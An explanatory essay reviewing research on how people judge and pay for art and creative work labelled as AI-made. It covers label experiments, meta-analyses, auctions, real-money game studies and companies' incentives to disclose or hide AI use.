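Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If human-labelled pictures average 3.2 and AI-labelled ones 3.0, and scores typically spread about one point around the average, *d* is 0.2. To see what that means, draw one human-labelled rating and one AI-labelled rating at random. With no effect, the human-labelled one would be higher half the time, ignoring ties. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, it is higher about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2, and about 64%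 of the time when *d* is 0.5. (The percentage is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d* divided by √2.)

These are the results from Bellaiche and colleagues, with the same conversion:

| What people rated | *d* | Chance that a random human-labelled score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 55% |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 56% |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 63% |
| Worth | 0.61 | 67% |

Labelling a picture as AI-made or human-made made little difference to how much people liked it, but considerably more to how profound or valuable they thought it was. Even on worth, where the effect was largest, a random AI-labelled picture would be rated above a random human-labelled one about a third of the time.

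The effect also appears with newer, better pictures than Artbreeder's. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and asked more than 240 people to pick the AI painting out of pairs. They kept 94 that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-made. In their first experiment, 65 participants saw these paintings in pairs, with one labelled as AI-made and the other as human-made. They liked the AI-labelled paintings 0.42 points less on a seven-point scale. The effect size was also about 0.42.

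Participants who see both labels may guess what the researchers are looking for. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, avoided this by showing each person only one kind of label. Their 470 American participants included a group who saw no pictures. People who thought AI had made the pictures appreciated them less than people who thought a human had. This difference may not be due only to who was credited, because the description of the supposed human artist, Mika J. Baker, included a year of birth and a college education, while the description of the AI briefly explained the technology. Seeing pictures attributed to AI had no clear effect on how threatening people found AI or what they thought of art as a career.

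### The average effect, and how much it varies

Alwin de Rooij, a researcher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, combined the results of many such experiments in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). This kind of study, called a meta-analysis, calculates average effects across studies. De Rooij searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 and sorted their measurements into three groups:

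| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and valuation, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning and skill, such as profundity and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is a small effect and about 0.5 is a moderate one. Bellaiche and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single set of pictures. The result for perception is the strangest, because people judge even a picture's colours less favourably when they think AI made it, but this result also rests on the fewest studies.

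The results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, even after de Rooij accounted for several differences between them, so he doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger among older participants and much weaker among younger ones. It was also stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. Compared with abstract pictures, pictures of recognisable things reduced the bias in judgments of meaning but increased it in emotional responses.

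De Rooij thinks the age difference may reflect a generational shift, in which case the bias could fade as it did with photography. That is possible, but age and setting are hard to separate, because laboratory experiments often use students and online ones reach older people. Bellaiche and colleagues found no link between age and bias among the people in their online sample. Young people in laboratories can also show a clear bias. Zhang and colleagues' first 60 participants were about 21 on average, and they rated AI-labelled paintings lower on creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and liking, with effect sizes from 0.63 to 0.92. (Those figures look much larger than Bellaiche's, but researchers calculate *d* in several ways when the same people rate both kinds of picture, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.)

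De Rooij also warns that many of the experiments present AI as an independent artist. Artists mostly use it as a material they respond to, as Paul Freeman did in Calgary. Telling people that a machine made a painting alone may raise fears of AI replacing humans, and so provoke a stronger reaction than Freeman's insects in a library would. De Rooij is planning gallery and museum experiments that more closely match how artists use AI, with the first results due in late 2026.

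### Why the label lowers ratings

One explanation is that people value effort and assume AI makes none. Bellaiche and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 148 people rated the same thirty paintings. They also rated how much effort and time each painting seemed to have taken, how much emotion it stirred, how personally meaningful it was, and how easily they could imagine a story in it. The human label raised all five of these ratings. The more effort people thought a painting had taken, the more the human label raised their ratings of its beauty and how much they liked it.

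By contrast, the more of a story people could imagine in a painting, the better it did under the AI label compared with the human one. Among paintings with the same ratings for emotion, story, meaning and effort, people liked the AI-labelled ones slightly more, except those they gave the top score for effort. This suggests that the human label works largely by leading people to see more effort and feeling in a picture. But the researchers didn't vary what they told people about effort, and people who like a painting may assume for that reason that it was hard to make.

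Zhang and colleagues told 60 students that an AI called SuperPainter had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students then rated paintings supposedly by human artists, ordinary AI and SuperPainter. They ranked the human artists highest for effort and ordinary AI lowest, and their ratings for creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy followed the same order. But they didn't clearly like SuperPainter's pictures more than ordinary AI's. The test also doesn't separate the effect of perceived effort from that of expected quality, because a student might expect a system that cost 500 million yuan to paint better, however long it took.

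*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond to signs of effort shown alongside a work. Videos of the process and information about the time spent had the most influence on how authentic and valuable people thought the work was, while imperfections had little. These signs also improved people's opinion of AI-generated work. This partly answers whether learning about the time and effort behind AI art would make people less averse to it, a question that *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* left open in 2025.

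A second explanation is that people want creativity to remain something only humans have. Kobe Millet and colleagues tested this in *Defending humankind* (2023). According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, participants thought art was less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. Both effects were stronger among people who believed more firmly that creativity is uniquely human. The studies didn't show why those people rated the art lower. They may have been defending humanity's status, as the title suggests, or they may have sincerely believed that a machine can't be creative.

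Zhang and colleagues tried to create a sense of threat. They asked 120 students to choose the better of two paintings forty times, one supposedly by a company's employees and one by AI. Half the students read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and the other half read that it might buy the AI to replace them. Both groups chose the employees' paintings more often, but the second group did so by a wider margin. The researchers treat this as evidence that feeling threatened makes the bias worse. A simpler explanation may be that some students in the second group chose the employees' paintings to protect illustrators, who they had read could lose their jobs if the AI did well. Those choices would show little about how the paintings looked to them.

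The third explanation is that the bias is stronger when people compare AI work directly with human work. Wang and colleagues showed their pictures side by side because research from 2023 had found this effect. In that research, people rated two paintings in a row. They judged the second painting, labelled as human-made, to be more creative if the first had been labelled as AI-made than if both had been labelled as human-made. The result held in a sample of 789 people and again in a representative American sample of 709. When each person saw only one kind of label, the differences in how colourful or complex the pictures seemed mostly disappeared, but people still thought AI-labelled pictures showed less skill and were worth less.

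Seeing AI art can therefore make human art look better, which is some comfort to artists. It also means experiments that show people both labels probably exaggerate how much an AI label would lower their rating of a picture seen by itself.

### A glance and a longer look

Wang and colleagues also tested when the label has its effect. In their second experiment, 126 students first clicked a button to confirm the label of each painting. Half then saw the painting for half a second while trying to remember a four-digit number, and had two and a half seconds to rate it on first impression. The others had at least five seconds to look and were told to think about the work's intended meaning before rating it. The AI label lowered a picture's rating by 0.11 points on the seven-point scale in the hurried group and by 0.45 points in the other.

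People evidently don't dislike AI pictures at first sight. Wang and colleagues suggest that viewers who look longer try to work out what a picture means, and get stuck because they assume nobody meant anything by it. This fits the expression view well, but the instructions may have helped produce the result. People asked to consider the intended meaning of something that supposedly has no intention behind it might understandably rate it lower. The researchers also didn't ask anyone how much intention they saw.

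In the third experiment, about half of the 127 participants saw a text of around 30 words with each picture. One text described a figure sitting alone in a snowy forest and suggested that the grey tones might evoke stillness or longing. GPT-4 wrote the texts, and the researchers edited them so that they never mentioned a maker. The AI label lowered a picture's rating by 0.40 points without a text and by 0.12 with one, mostly because people rated the AI-labelled pictures higher when they had a text.

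The texts supplied a possible meaning but no author, and that removed more than two thirds of the gap. This is hard to explain if people rate AI pictures lower only because nobody is expressing anything through them. Perhaps people took the text as a sign that somebody had found the picture worth thinking about. Or perhaps they just need help getting interested, and are more willing to assume a picture is worth their attention when they think a person painted it.

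Emotion may also play a part, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues asked 42 students to concentrate on the feelings in each picture and 43 others to concentrate on technique. The instructions didn't work, since the two groups reported paying about the same attention to emotion. Both groups paid more attention to emotion when a picture was labelled "human", and pictures that got this attention also got higher ratings. The attention may have raised the ratings, or students may have paid more attention to emotion in pictures they already liked. The researchers looked for this link only after their planned test had failed.

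Their last study suggests that the bias doesn't extend to everything AI produces. They asked 102 students to rate uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin or preserving flowers in it. Students who saw labels rated the "AI" ideas about as novel and useful as the "human" ones. The sample was small, and the evidence that the label made no difference to novelty was weak. But the contrast makes sense, because a good use for resin is just as good whoever thought of it, and few people look for contact with another mind in a practical object.

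### Judging without a label

Outside experiments, most pictures have no reliable label, so people have to guess whether AI made them. In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on Astral Codex Ten and asked readers which ones humans had made. Twenty-four were well-regarded human works, ranging from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustration. The other twenty-six came from people who make AI art, and Alexander left out any with obvious faults such as malformed hands. He called it the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether people can tell their answers from a human's.

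In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 people who took the test. The median score for telling AI pictures from human ones was 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Participants mistook 42% of the AI pictures for human work and correctly identified 63% of the human ones. The picture most often chosen as a favourite was *Riverside Cafe*, an AI picture that 69% of people thought was human work. AI pictures made up 52% of the test and 56% of people's favourites.

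Chen and colleagues studied how liking a picture relates to thinking that a human made it. Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had guessed its maker, 77% thought a human had made it, compared with 55% of other people who judged the same pictures. After the researchers adjusted for how often each person guessed "human" and how human-made each picture looked to people in general, people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite.

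For every one of the 50 pictures, the people who liked it best were at least slightly more likely than everyone else to think a human had made it. Few people thought the AI picture *Ancient Gate* was human-made, but 22% of those who liked it best did, compared with 9% of everyone else. The link was about as strong for AI favourites as for human ones. It was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so it can't come mainly from recognising famous paintings.

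Participants also gave their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 for the most negative to 5 for the most positive:

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Of those, share who thought it human | Had an AI favourite they thought human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% |

In every group, between a third and two fifths of people had a favourite picture that was made by AI but that they thought was made by a human. The people who disliked AI art most did slightly better than the others on the test as a whole, but only 20% of those whose favourite was an AI picture realised it. Somebody can think most AI art is dreadful and still love one example without being a hypocrite.

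The readers of one blog who chose to take an online test are probably more interested in AI than most people, and the test's pictures were meant to be hard to judge. The percentages would be different for ordinary people looking at whatever pictures they come across on their phones.

### Which comes first, liking or belief

People may like a picture more because they think a human made it. Label experiments show that this can happen. It would also explain why the link was strongest (24.8 points) among people with the lowest opinion of AI art and weakest (16.6 points) among those with the highest. Participants also named their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from those they had already decided were human-made.

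But people may also reason in the opposite direction. If a picture moves me, and I think machines can't produce anything moving, I will conclude that a person made it. A few participants gave this kind of reason. One who guessed "human" wrote, "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". Only 1.7% of the comments on pictures used words such as "beautiful", "soul" or "creative" as praise, while 13.9% mentioned hands, errors or other technical clues.

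Something else could lead a viewer both to like a picture and to think a human made it, such as sensing a purpose behind its arrangement. Or people may just want their answers to be consistent.

Chen and colleagues turned to an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human". They also rated the AI poems higher on average, so using quality as a clue misled them. Asking for the rating first doesn't establish that liking a poem leads people to believe a human wrote it, because a reader may suspect a machine by the second line and rate the poem with that in mind.

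Enjoying a picture may lead people to believe a human made it, or the belief may come first. To find out which, researchers need to change how much people enjoy a picture without changing the picture. Chen and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from research on mood. People in a good mood rate their whole lives as more satisfying, unless someone points out what has cheered them up. If viewers use their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, reminding them that some of it has another source should weaken the link between pleasure and belief. If the belief comes first, the reminder should make little difference. The test would work only if the reminder didn't also change how people looked at the picture.

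### Prejudice or a reasonable response

The result for colour is the best evidence of prejudice. A yellow is equally bright whether a person or an AI put it there, so people who rate it as duller under an AI label are letting their opinion of the maker affect a judgment about colour alone. But this effect is small. The label has a larger effect on ratings of meaning and skill, where the maker does matter, as it did to Dutton's listener when he learned that engineers had sped up the pianist's playing.

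In the theoretical paper *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) makes a point similar to Minarik's, that people value art partly by tracing it back to what a person did, which they often can't do with AI work. Dolese calls the expectations behind this "lay theories", informal beliefs about creativity that include a good deal of myth, such as the sudden spark of inspiration. So people's reaction to AI art could be sensible in general and still rest on mistakes, for example if they assume that nobody worked on a picture that took months.

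Other writers defend the preference. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* discusses 16 experiments in which people consistently thought less of writing with an AI label. It argues that this isn't unfair, because a bias towards human creation is part of our relationship with art. That may be right, but the experiments don't show it, since even a deep and lasting bias can be unfair.

Some people may also rate AI pictures lower because they object to scraping or to the loss of artists' jobs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a judgment about values rather than confusion about the picture. Although a beauty rating is an odd way to express such an objection, most of these experiments give participants no better one.

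More ratings from experiments like these wouldn't settle whether the maker is part of what makes a picture good. Suppose a formalist, who judges a picture only by what people can see, and Derek Matravers both read that the label lowered liking by 0.42 points. The formalist would call this prejudice, because nothing visible changed. Matravers could say that participants learned the most important fact about the work. The AI Art Turing Test wouldn't change either one's mind. The formalist would say that it shows how good AI pictures are when nobody knows their origin, but Matravers already expected people to admire AI imitations about as much as the originals.

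Experiments can check whether people apply their own reasons consistently. Someone who objects to AI art because nobody is expressing anything should object much less to a picture that an artist spent months steering than to the first result of a one-line prompt. The same person should be disappointed by a painting whose painter felt nothing and did it for the money. If people marked down both AI pictures equally and didn't mark down the painting, it would be hard to believe that missing expression was the reason. Most label experiments can't test this, because they label pictures only as "AI" or "human".

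## Whether buyers pay less for AI-made work

People give up nothing when they rate a picture half a point lower because of an AI label, but if they refuse to buy it, they have to go without or find another one. Economists therefore distinguish opinions from willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for something, and they trust a stated figure more when the buyer actually has to pay. Chen and colleagues use the term "human premium" for the extra value people give a work because they believe a person made it. That premium is a commercial problem for a company that sells generated pictures only if it affects what people buy or how much they pay.

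### What people say they would pay

*What Consumers Prefer*, a blog post by Arnold (2026), cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that 50% of American consumers would prefer to do business with brands that avoid generative AI in advertising and other material for customers. People can state a preference in a survey without paying for it, and the figure doesn't measure how many of them would still choose a company's shoes if they cost $5 more. Many customers also won't notice which adverts used AI.

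In the "Struggle Premium" survey by Sultana and colleagues, 51 of 70 people (72.9%) said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But 50 of the 70 were students, and the researchers had picked people who regularly look at digital creative work. The question allowed only yes or no, so someone willing to pay one cent more counted the same as someone willing to pay double. Participants could also easily have guessed which answer sounded better, because they had just looked at works shown with signs of their makers' effort, and the same part of the questionnaire asked whether AI art lacks a personal touch.

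People who say they would pay less don't always do so. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or an AI. Partway through, participants rated the story and said how much of their pay for taking part they would give up to read the rest. Those who saw the AI label found the story less authentic and less evocative. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI writing, yet those who saw the AI label offered about as much as those who saw the human label and spent about as long reading.

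Someone halfway through a story may pay to find out what happens, whoever wrote it, but might have refused to buy an AI story in the first place. A picture doesn't give buyers that reason to pay. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a low rating needn't reduce spending than that buyers don't care about authorship.

### What an average of −0.21 means for a company

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 measurements from experiments with 76,142 people. The measurements covered what people felt about AI, how competent they thought it was, and what they chose to do. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to a human, with an effect size of −0.21. The true average probably lies between −0.29 and −0.14, but the result of a study in a new setting could be expected to fall anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78.

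Suppose a greeting-card publisher is thinking of switching to generated pictures. At −1.20, a randomly chosen response to the human version would be more favourable than one to the AI version about 80% of the time. At 0.78, the AI version would win about 71% of the time. If results in different settings follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them would favour AI. The publisher therefore can't assume that customers will mildly dislike the new cards just because people mildly dislike AI on average. More studies of the same kind would hardly narrow the range, because most of the spread comes from real differences between settings. Selling the same card under two honest labels, one for pictures an artist drew and one for pictures a generator made, isn't possible, but the publisher could sell matched cards of each kind in a few shops and count. (An effect size of −0.21 also doesn't mean a 21%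 discount, since it measures differences in response and not in price.)

Most of the experiments were about subjects far from art, such as medical advice and investment. In 90% of the measurements, participants only read a description of the AI and never saw what it could do. People responded most negatively to AI in transport (−0.80) and much less negatively in entertainment and lifestyle (−0.18). They also minded AI less when it had limited autonomy (−0.05) than when it worked largely by itself (−0.28), which is encouraging for artists who use generators as one tool among several.

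Aversion seems to have declined, from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. But the studies stop in 2023, so few can have involved the image generators that reached the public in 2022. Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the effect shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but the evidence is mixed. The average was −0.16 in the 52 measurements where participants' choices had real consequences for them and −0.22 in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average outside the laboratory was no smaller, at −0.25 across 21 measurements.

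### Bidding for prints

A few researchers have sold actual pictures. *Valuing AI Art* (2024), a plan written before the experiment, describes laboratory auctions of human and AI artworks that people could not reliably tell apart. In the title of their 2025 paper, Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker described their results as "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

The plan for a larger online experiment, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), explains how such an auction works. Each bidder gets £12 and sees ten postcard-like A5 prints, either all human-made or all AI-made, and correctly labelled as such. Bidders compete in groups of four, and in one randomly drawn round the highest bidder wins the print but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what a print is worth to you, because bidding less can lose you a bargain and bidding more can make you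 overpay.

The human pictures come from art students, a university library and a German museum, and the AI ones from Midjourney. To control for quality, the researchers match each human picture with an AI picture that people in an earlier survey would have paid about the same for without knowing its origin. They predict lower bids for the AI prints. With 252 people in each group, they expect to detect a difference of about 58p if bids vary as much as they did in the laboratory, so they could easily miss a premium of 20p on a print. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining* (2026) announces another working paper by the team, which compares preferences for human and AI production in two kinds of product.

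### A market for one-minute games

The most thorough real-money experiment tested computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,025 Americans for three studies in the summer of 2026. In the first, 296 people each designed three games with an AI coding agent. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and had three rounds to request changes, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one message with ideas for the same basic game, and the same coding agent carried them out. The language model could not test the game or request further changes.

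The participants then acted as buyers. After trying a new game, they named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. The computer drew a random price. If it was below the buyer's offer, the buyer paid the drawn price and played the new game. Otherwise, the buyer played the basic one for free. As in the print auction, buyers did best by naming their true limit. As noted earlier, the offers averaged 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones.

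In the second study, 180 people from creative industries, 51 of them in video games, designed games in the same way. In the third, 549 new buyers chose among games by amateurs, professionals and the AI. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs', but buyers offered 0.16 standard deviations less for them than for the AI's. Before seeing the AI's idea, the professionals had expected buyers to offer 17 cents more for their own games than for the AI's.

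So far this only shows that the AI made better games. To find out whether buyers cared who had designed them, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers and not others. The table gives the extra amount that buyers offered for AI-designed games:

| | Buyers not told who designed the game | Buyers told |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents |
| First and third studies combined | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents |

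Telling buyers who designed each game shrank the AI's lead slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. If buyers valued human design for its own sake, the lead should have shrunk more clearly. In the third study, knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no detectable difference. Buyers had paid attention, since they correctly recalled who had designed 93% of the games. Those who weren't told couldn't guess which games were human-designed. They gave AI-designed games a 59% chance of being human-designed and human-designed games a 58% chance.

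A small premium for human-made work could still exist. Based on the published figures, the combined results are compatible with a label that cuts the AI's lead by as much as 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what people offered for a human-designed game. The evidence is much stronger against a large premium of the kind an illustrator might hope for after reading the Struggle Premium survey.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to art. Buyers played each game for about a minute and had little reason to care about anything but fun. A game they rated one standard deviation more fun was worth about 15 cents more to them. They couldn't hang the games on a wall, give them to a friend or get to know the designers, who were strangers from a survey website. The human designers had also used an AI, so the label distinguished a person working with an AI from an AI working alone. Someone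 who would pay extra for a hand-painted portrait might see little difference between the two.

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might care more about human work if they knew the producer. They doubt how far their results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books, but expect the results to hold for ordinary mid-level creative jobs. That is plausible for much commercial illustration, since few people who pick up a leaflet about recycling wonder who illustrated it.

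### What sells, and who admits to using AI

Real markets involve more money, but the seller decides what to make, how to present it and whether to mention AI. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, points out that producers have financial reasons to hide AI's role, partly because American copyright covers only human authorship, so anyone may freely copy much AI-generated work.

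This makes it hard to learn much from the sales of games that carry an AI disclosure. If the 40 most polished of 100 games made with AI don't disclose the AI use, the other 60 would probably sell worse than the average game even if no buyer read the disclosure. The 40 would count as human-made and raise that group's average. A small studio with no money for artists is also more likely to use AI, and it has no money for advertising either.

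The same problem affects other products. Fortune (2026) gives two explanations for the unpopularity of AI-made apps on an online marketplace. Customers may want something with a human contribution, or the apps may be worse because AI lets people with little experience make them. In the first case, a company would need to hide or drop the AI, and in the second, it would need to hire a better designer.

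The evidence from music is also mixed. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated songs, and even preferred them, until they learned that AI had made them. *Liking Without Endorsing* reports experiments suggesting that authorship matters less to people's judgment of quality once they have heard the music, and notes that some AI songs have reached the charts. The streaming company Deezer receives 75,000 AI-made tracks a day, but its head of research, quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, said that real listening to them "is not gaining much traction" once fraudulent plays are removed. Low listening needn't mean dislike, since an unpromoted track is unlikely to find an audience whoever made it.

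Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image marketplace where customers bought large numbers of pictures labelled as AI-made. Every picture had the same price, so customers could not pay more for human-made ones.

### Christie's AI sale

In February and March 2025, the auction house Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art. It sold 28 of 34 lots for a total of $728,784. Ocula reports that this beat Christie's expectations. The prices in *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) look less encouraging.

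Auction estimates leave out the buyer's fee, but the reported prices include it. Every price on van Heerden's list becomes a round number after subtracting a fee of 26% of the winning bid. Refik Anadol's moving picture based on images from space, for example, went for $277,200, which means a bid of $220,000 against an estimate of $150,000 to $200,000. On this basis, four lots beat their estimates, nine fell within them and fourteen sold for less. Six didn't sell, including Pindar Van Arman's *Emerging Faces*, which Christie's had expected to fetch at least $180,000. (This leaves out a canvas by Alexander Reben that a robot painted during the sale, one square inch for every $100 bid. Its estimate ran from $100 to $1,728,000. It made $8,190 and stayed mostly blank.)

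Anadol's work brought in 38% of the total, so the sale was a success for one famous artist but rather disappointing for most of the others. This doesn't show that AI lowered the prices. One of the unsold pictures was titled *Nightcall (Not AI)*, and Christie's may have set its estimates too high. Steven Sacks, who founded a New York gallery for digital art, thought the choice of works could have been better, according to Gulf News' *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses*.

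Measuring an AI discount would require similar works by the same artists, made without AI and sold to the same people. The bidders were also unusual, since about 37% of those who registered were new to Christie's. The Art Newspaper (2025) cites research finding that new buyers are more open to AI art than established collectors.

Christie's also sold these works much as it sells any others. Van Heerden observes that the lots typically appeared under a human artist's name and year of birth, and many came with a physical object. *Golden Breath*, by an AI system called Keke, was a canvas that British painters had copied by hand from the generated picture, and it sold for $21,420. Two tapestries of Marie Antoinette as a cyborg, by the musician Grimes and others, sold for $25,200. Buyers were paying for names and objects as well as for what the software produced, so we can't tell from the sale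 what anyone would pay for a generated picture with neither.

Some buyers want a work because a machine made it. In November 2024 a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot, sold at Sotheby's for $1.08 million, far above its estimate, according to Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint*. The Art Newspaper reported that Botto, an AI artist guided by feedback from about 5,000 people, had earned $6 million by March 2025, though its picture at Christie's went unsold. A collector may want the first notable painting by a robot, but such paintings will be harder to sell once there are many of them.

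### Paying extra for fair training

Buyers who object to scraping might pay more for a picture if it came from a licensed model or if artists received some of the money. Tests of this are rare, and an early one relied on imaginary purchases. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, asked 168 people to choose repeatedly between two pieces of AI-generated wall art, or neither. The pieces differed in picture, material, price (from $14.99 to $49.99) and how the artist was paid. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much people value an improvement to a piece, by working out what price cut would make them equally likely to choose it.

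People valued a piece more when the artist whose style it used received a percentage of each sale. A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style had no clear effect. People also valued an assurance that the AI had used no particular artist's style. When asked directly, 87% agreed that artists should receive fair compensation when AI uses their style.

The result for the flat fee matters most for licensed models, because many licences work that way. An artist might get a few cents when a library sells a picture for training and nothing when a customer buys an AI-made poster. Perhaps people understand royalties better, as they do with books, or perhaps 168 people were too few to show a smaller effect. The experiment also showed people the artist's payment next to the price, whereas a shopper would have to look for that information and believe it. People find it easier to be generous when the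 money is imaginary, so a real sale might produce no premium.

The same researchers found that buyers wanted the artists' styles. Adding a named artist to the prompt raised the value of the wall art by an average of $4.67. In a separate test with T-shirts, the Czech illustrator Alphonse Mucha's style added $7.52, but Frida Kahlo's lowered the average value. A seller could therefore gain from using a living artist's name and gain more from paying the artist, but could keep the first gain without paying if customers never asked whether the artist was paid.

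### When a human premium is likely to affect prices

Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can identify it. They often can't tell by looking, so they have to trust a label, a dealer or the artist. An illustrator who sells prints at a fair and can talk to buyers about making them is in a better position than one whose pictures appear among thousands of others on a website.

A premium for human-made work is also more likely when the maker is part of what people are buying. People are much more likely to pay extra for a human-made portrait of their late mother, or an original canvas by a painter they follow, than for a human-made one-minute game or picture of a handshake for a company report. Rarity may increase the premium. According to *What Will Be Scarce?*, Imas and Mandel found that making a work exclusive added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to that of AI-generated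 art.

Comparison with AI work may also help artists. Columbia Business School suggests that human artists could protect their prices by drawing a clear contrast with AI, and *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people gave artists who work with AI more credit after considering art that AI had made alone. The research on music suggests that authorship matters most before people experience the work. If the same is true of pictures, the premium for human work should be larger for commissions, which customers pay for before seeing them, than for finished prints, which they can see first.

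Even if buyers pay more for human-made work, the difference may be too small to cover an artist's fee. Suppose an illustrator charges $1,000 more than a generated picture costs, and customers will pay $21 for a poster with the illustrator's work instead of $20. The publisher has to sell 1,000 posters to make up the extra cost. If it expects to sell only 200, it makes $800 more by using the generator, even though every customer would pay more for the illustrator's picture.

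## How public reaction changes what companies do

A publisher choosing between a generator and an illustrator has to consider public reaction as well as what customers will pay. People who would never have bought a poster may still complain online, but only if they learn that it came from a generator. Their complaints can reduce sales, force a reprint or put off illustrators the publisher wants to hire later.

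### The saving and the risk

A company that would otherwise pay an artist comes out ahead by using AI and keeping quiet if

*S* > *p* × *L*

where *S* is the money it saves, *p* is the probability of discovery and *L* is what discovery would cost it. The right-hand side is the expected loss, the average cost per decision if the company took the same risk many times. The company could also admit to using AI. That has a cost of its own, *D*, which the company pays for certain, so honesty is cheaper than secrecy only if *D* is smaller than *p* × *L*.

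Suppose a board-game publisher needs a box cover, and also some early sketches that only its own designers will use. All the figures are invented:

| | Box cover | Early sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from AI | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of discovery | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if discovered | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $800 |
| Net result of secret use | −$12,000 | +$7,200 |
| Net result of open use, if admitting it costs $10,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |

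If the publisher cares only about money, it will hire an artist for the cover and secretly use AI for the sketches. Angrier protest would hardly change its decision about the sketches, because the loss from being caught would have to exceed $400,000 to make using AI not worth the risk. A higher chance of discovery would change that decision much sooner, since above 20% the publisher would hire someone for the sketches too, even if the public got no angrier. Punishing companies that own up can also backfire, because this publisher would admit to the AI sketches only if doing so cost less than $800.

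Sometimes a freelancer takes the risk of using AI, and the company is exposed to the losses. Suppose an illustrator on a fixed fee saves $1,000 worth of time by generating a background, with a 5% chance of being caught and losing $10,000 of future work. The illustrator's expected loss is only $500, so it pays to cheat. The publisher's expected loss is $2,000, and it gets none of the saving.

In 2023, *Dungeons & Dragons* fans noticed distorted limbs in art for a forthcoming book. Fortune (2023) reported that Hasbro, which owns the game, had not known that an illustrator who had worked on it for nearly a decade was using AI. The company said the illustrator would not use AI on its work again, and it rewrote its guidelines to forbid other artists from using AI to generate art for the game. Such a rule gives freelancers more to lose by using AI, but it only works if someone checks their art.

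### Concept art in the summer of 2026

Concept artists draw costumes, creatures and places while a film is being planned. Much of their work never reaches the screen, so it resembles the publisher's early sketches, but studios now sell art books of this work to fans.

On 18 August 2026 Marvel published a $50 book of concept art for *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. Readers soon noticed warped taxis and fire escapes in a picture of a New York street. *Spider-Man: Brand New Day Concept Art Book Includes AI-Generated Image* (Parker, 2026) treated the use of AI as a fact and linked it to April layoffs at Marvel Studios, which hit the visual effects department hardest. The article's only evidence for that link is the timing, and nobody has established that AI made the picture.

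Comic Basics' *'Spider-Man: Brand New Day' Art Book AI Backlash Gets a Response* (2026) reports that the book's publisher denied the AI allegations and blamed a cloning tool and "photobashing", or pasting photographs together. Carter's *'Spider-Man: Brand New Day' Is Caught In a Tangled AI Web* (2026) attributes the denial more precisely, to a Reddit user who claimed to have designed the book's layout. Disney had not commented, so this was hardly an official statement.

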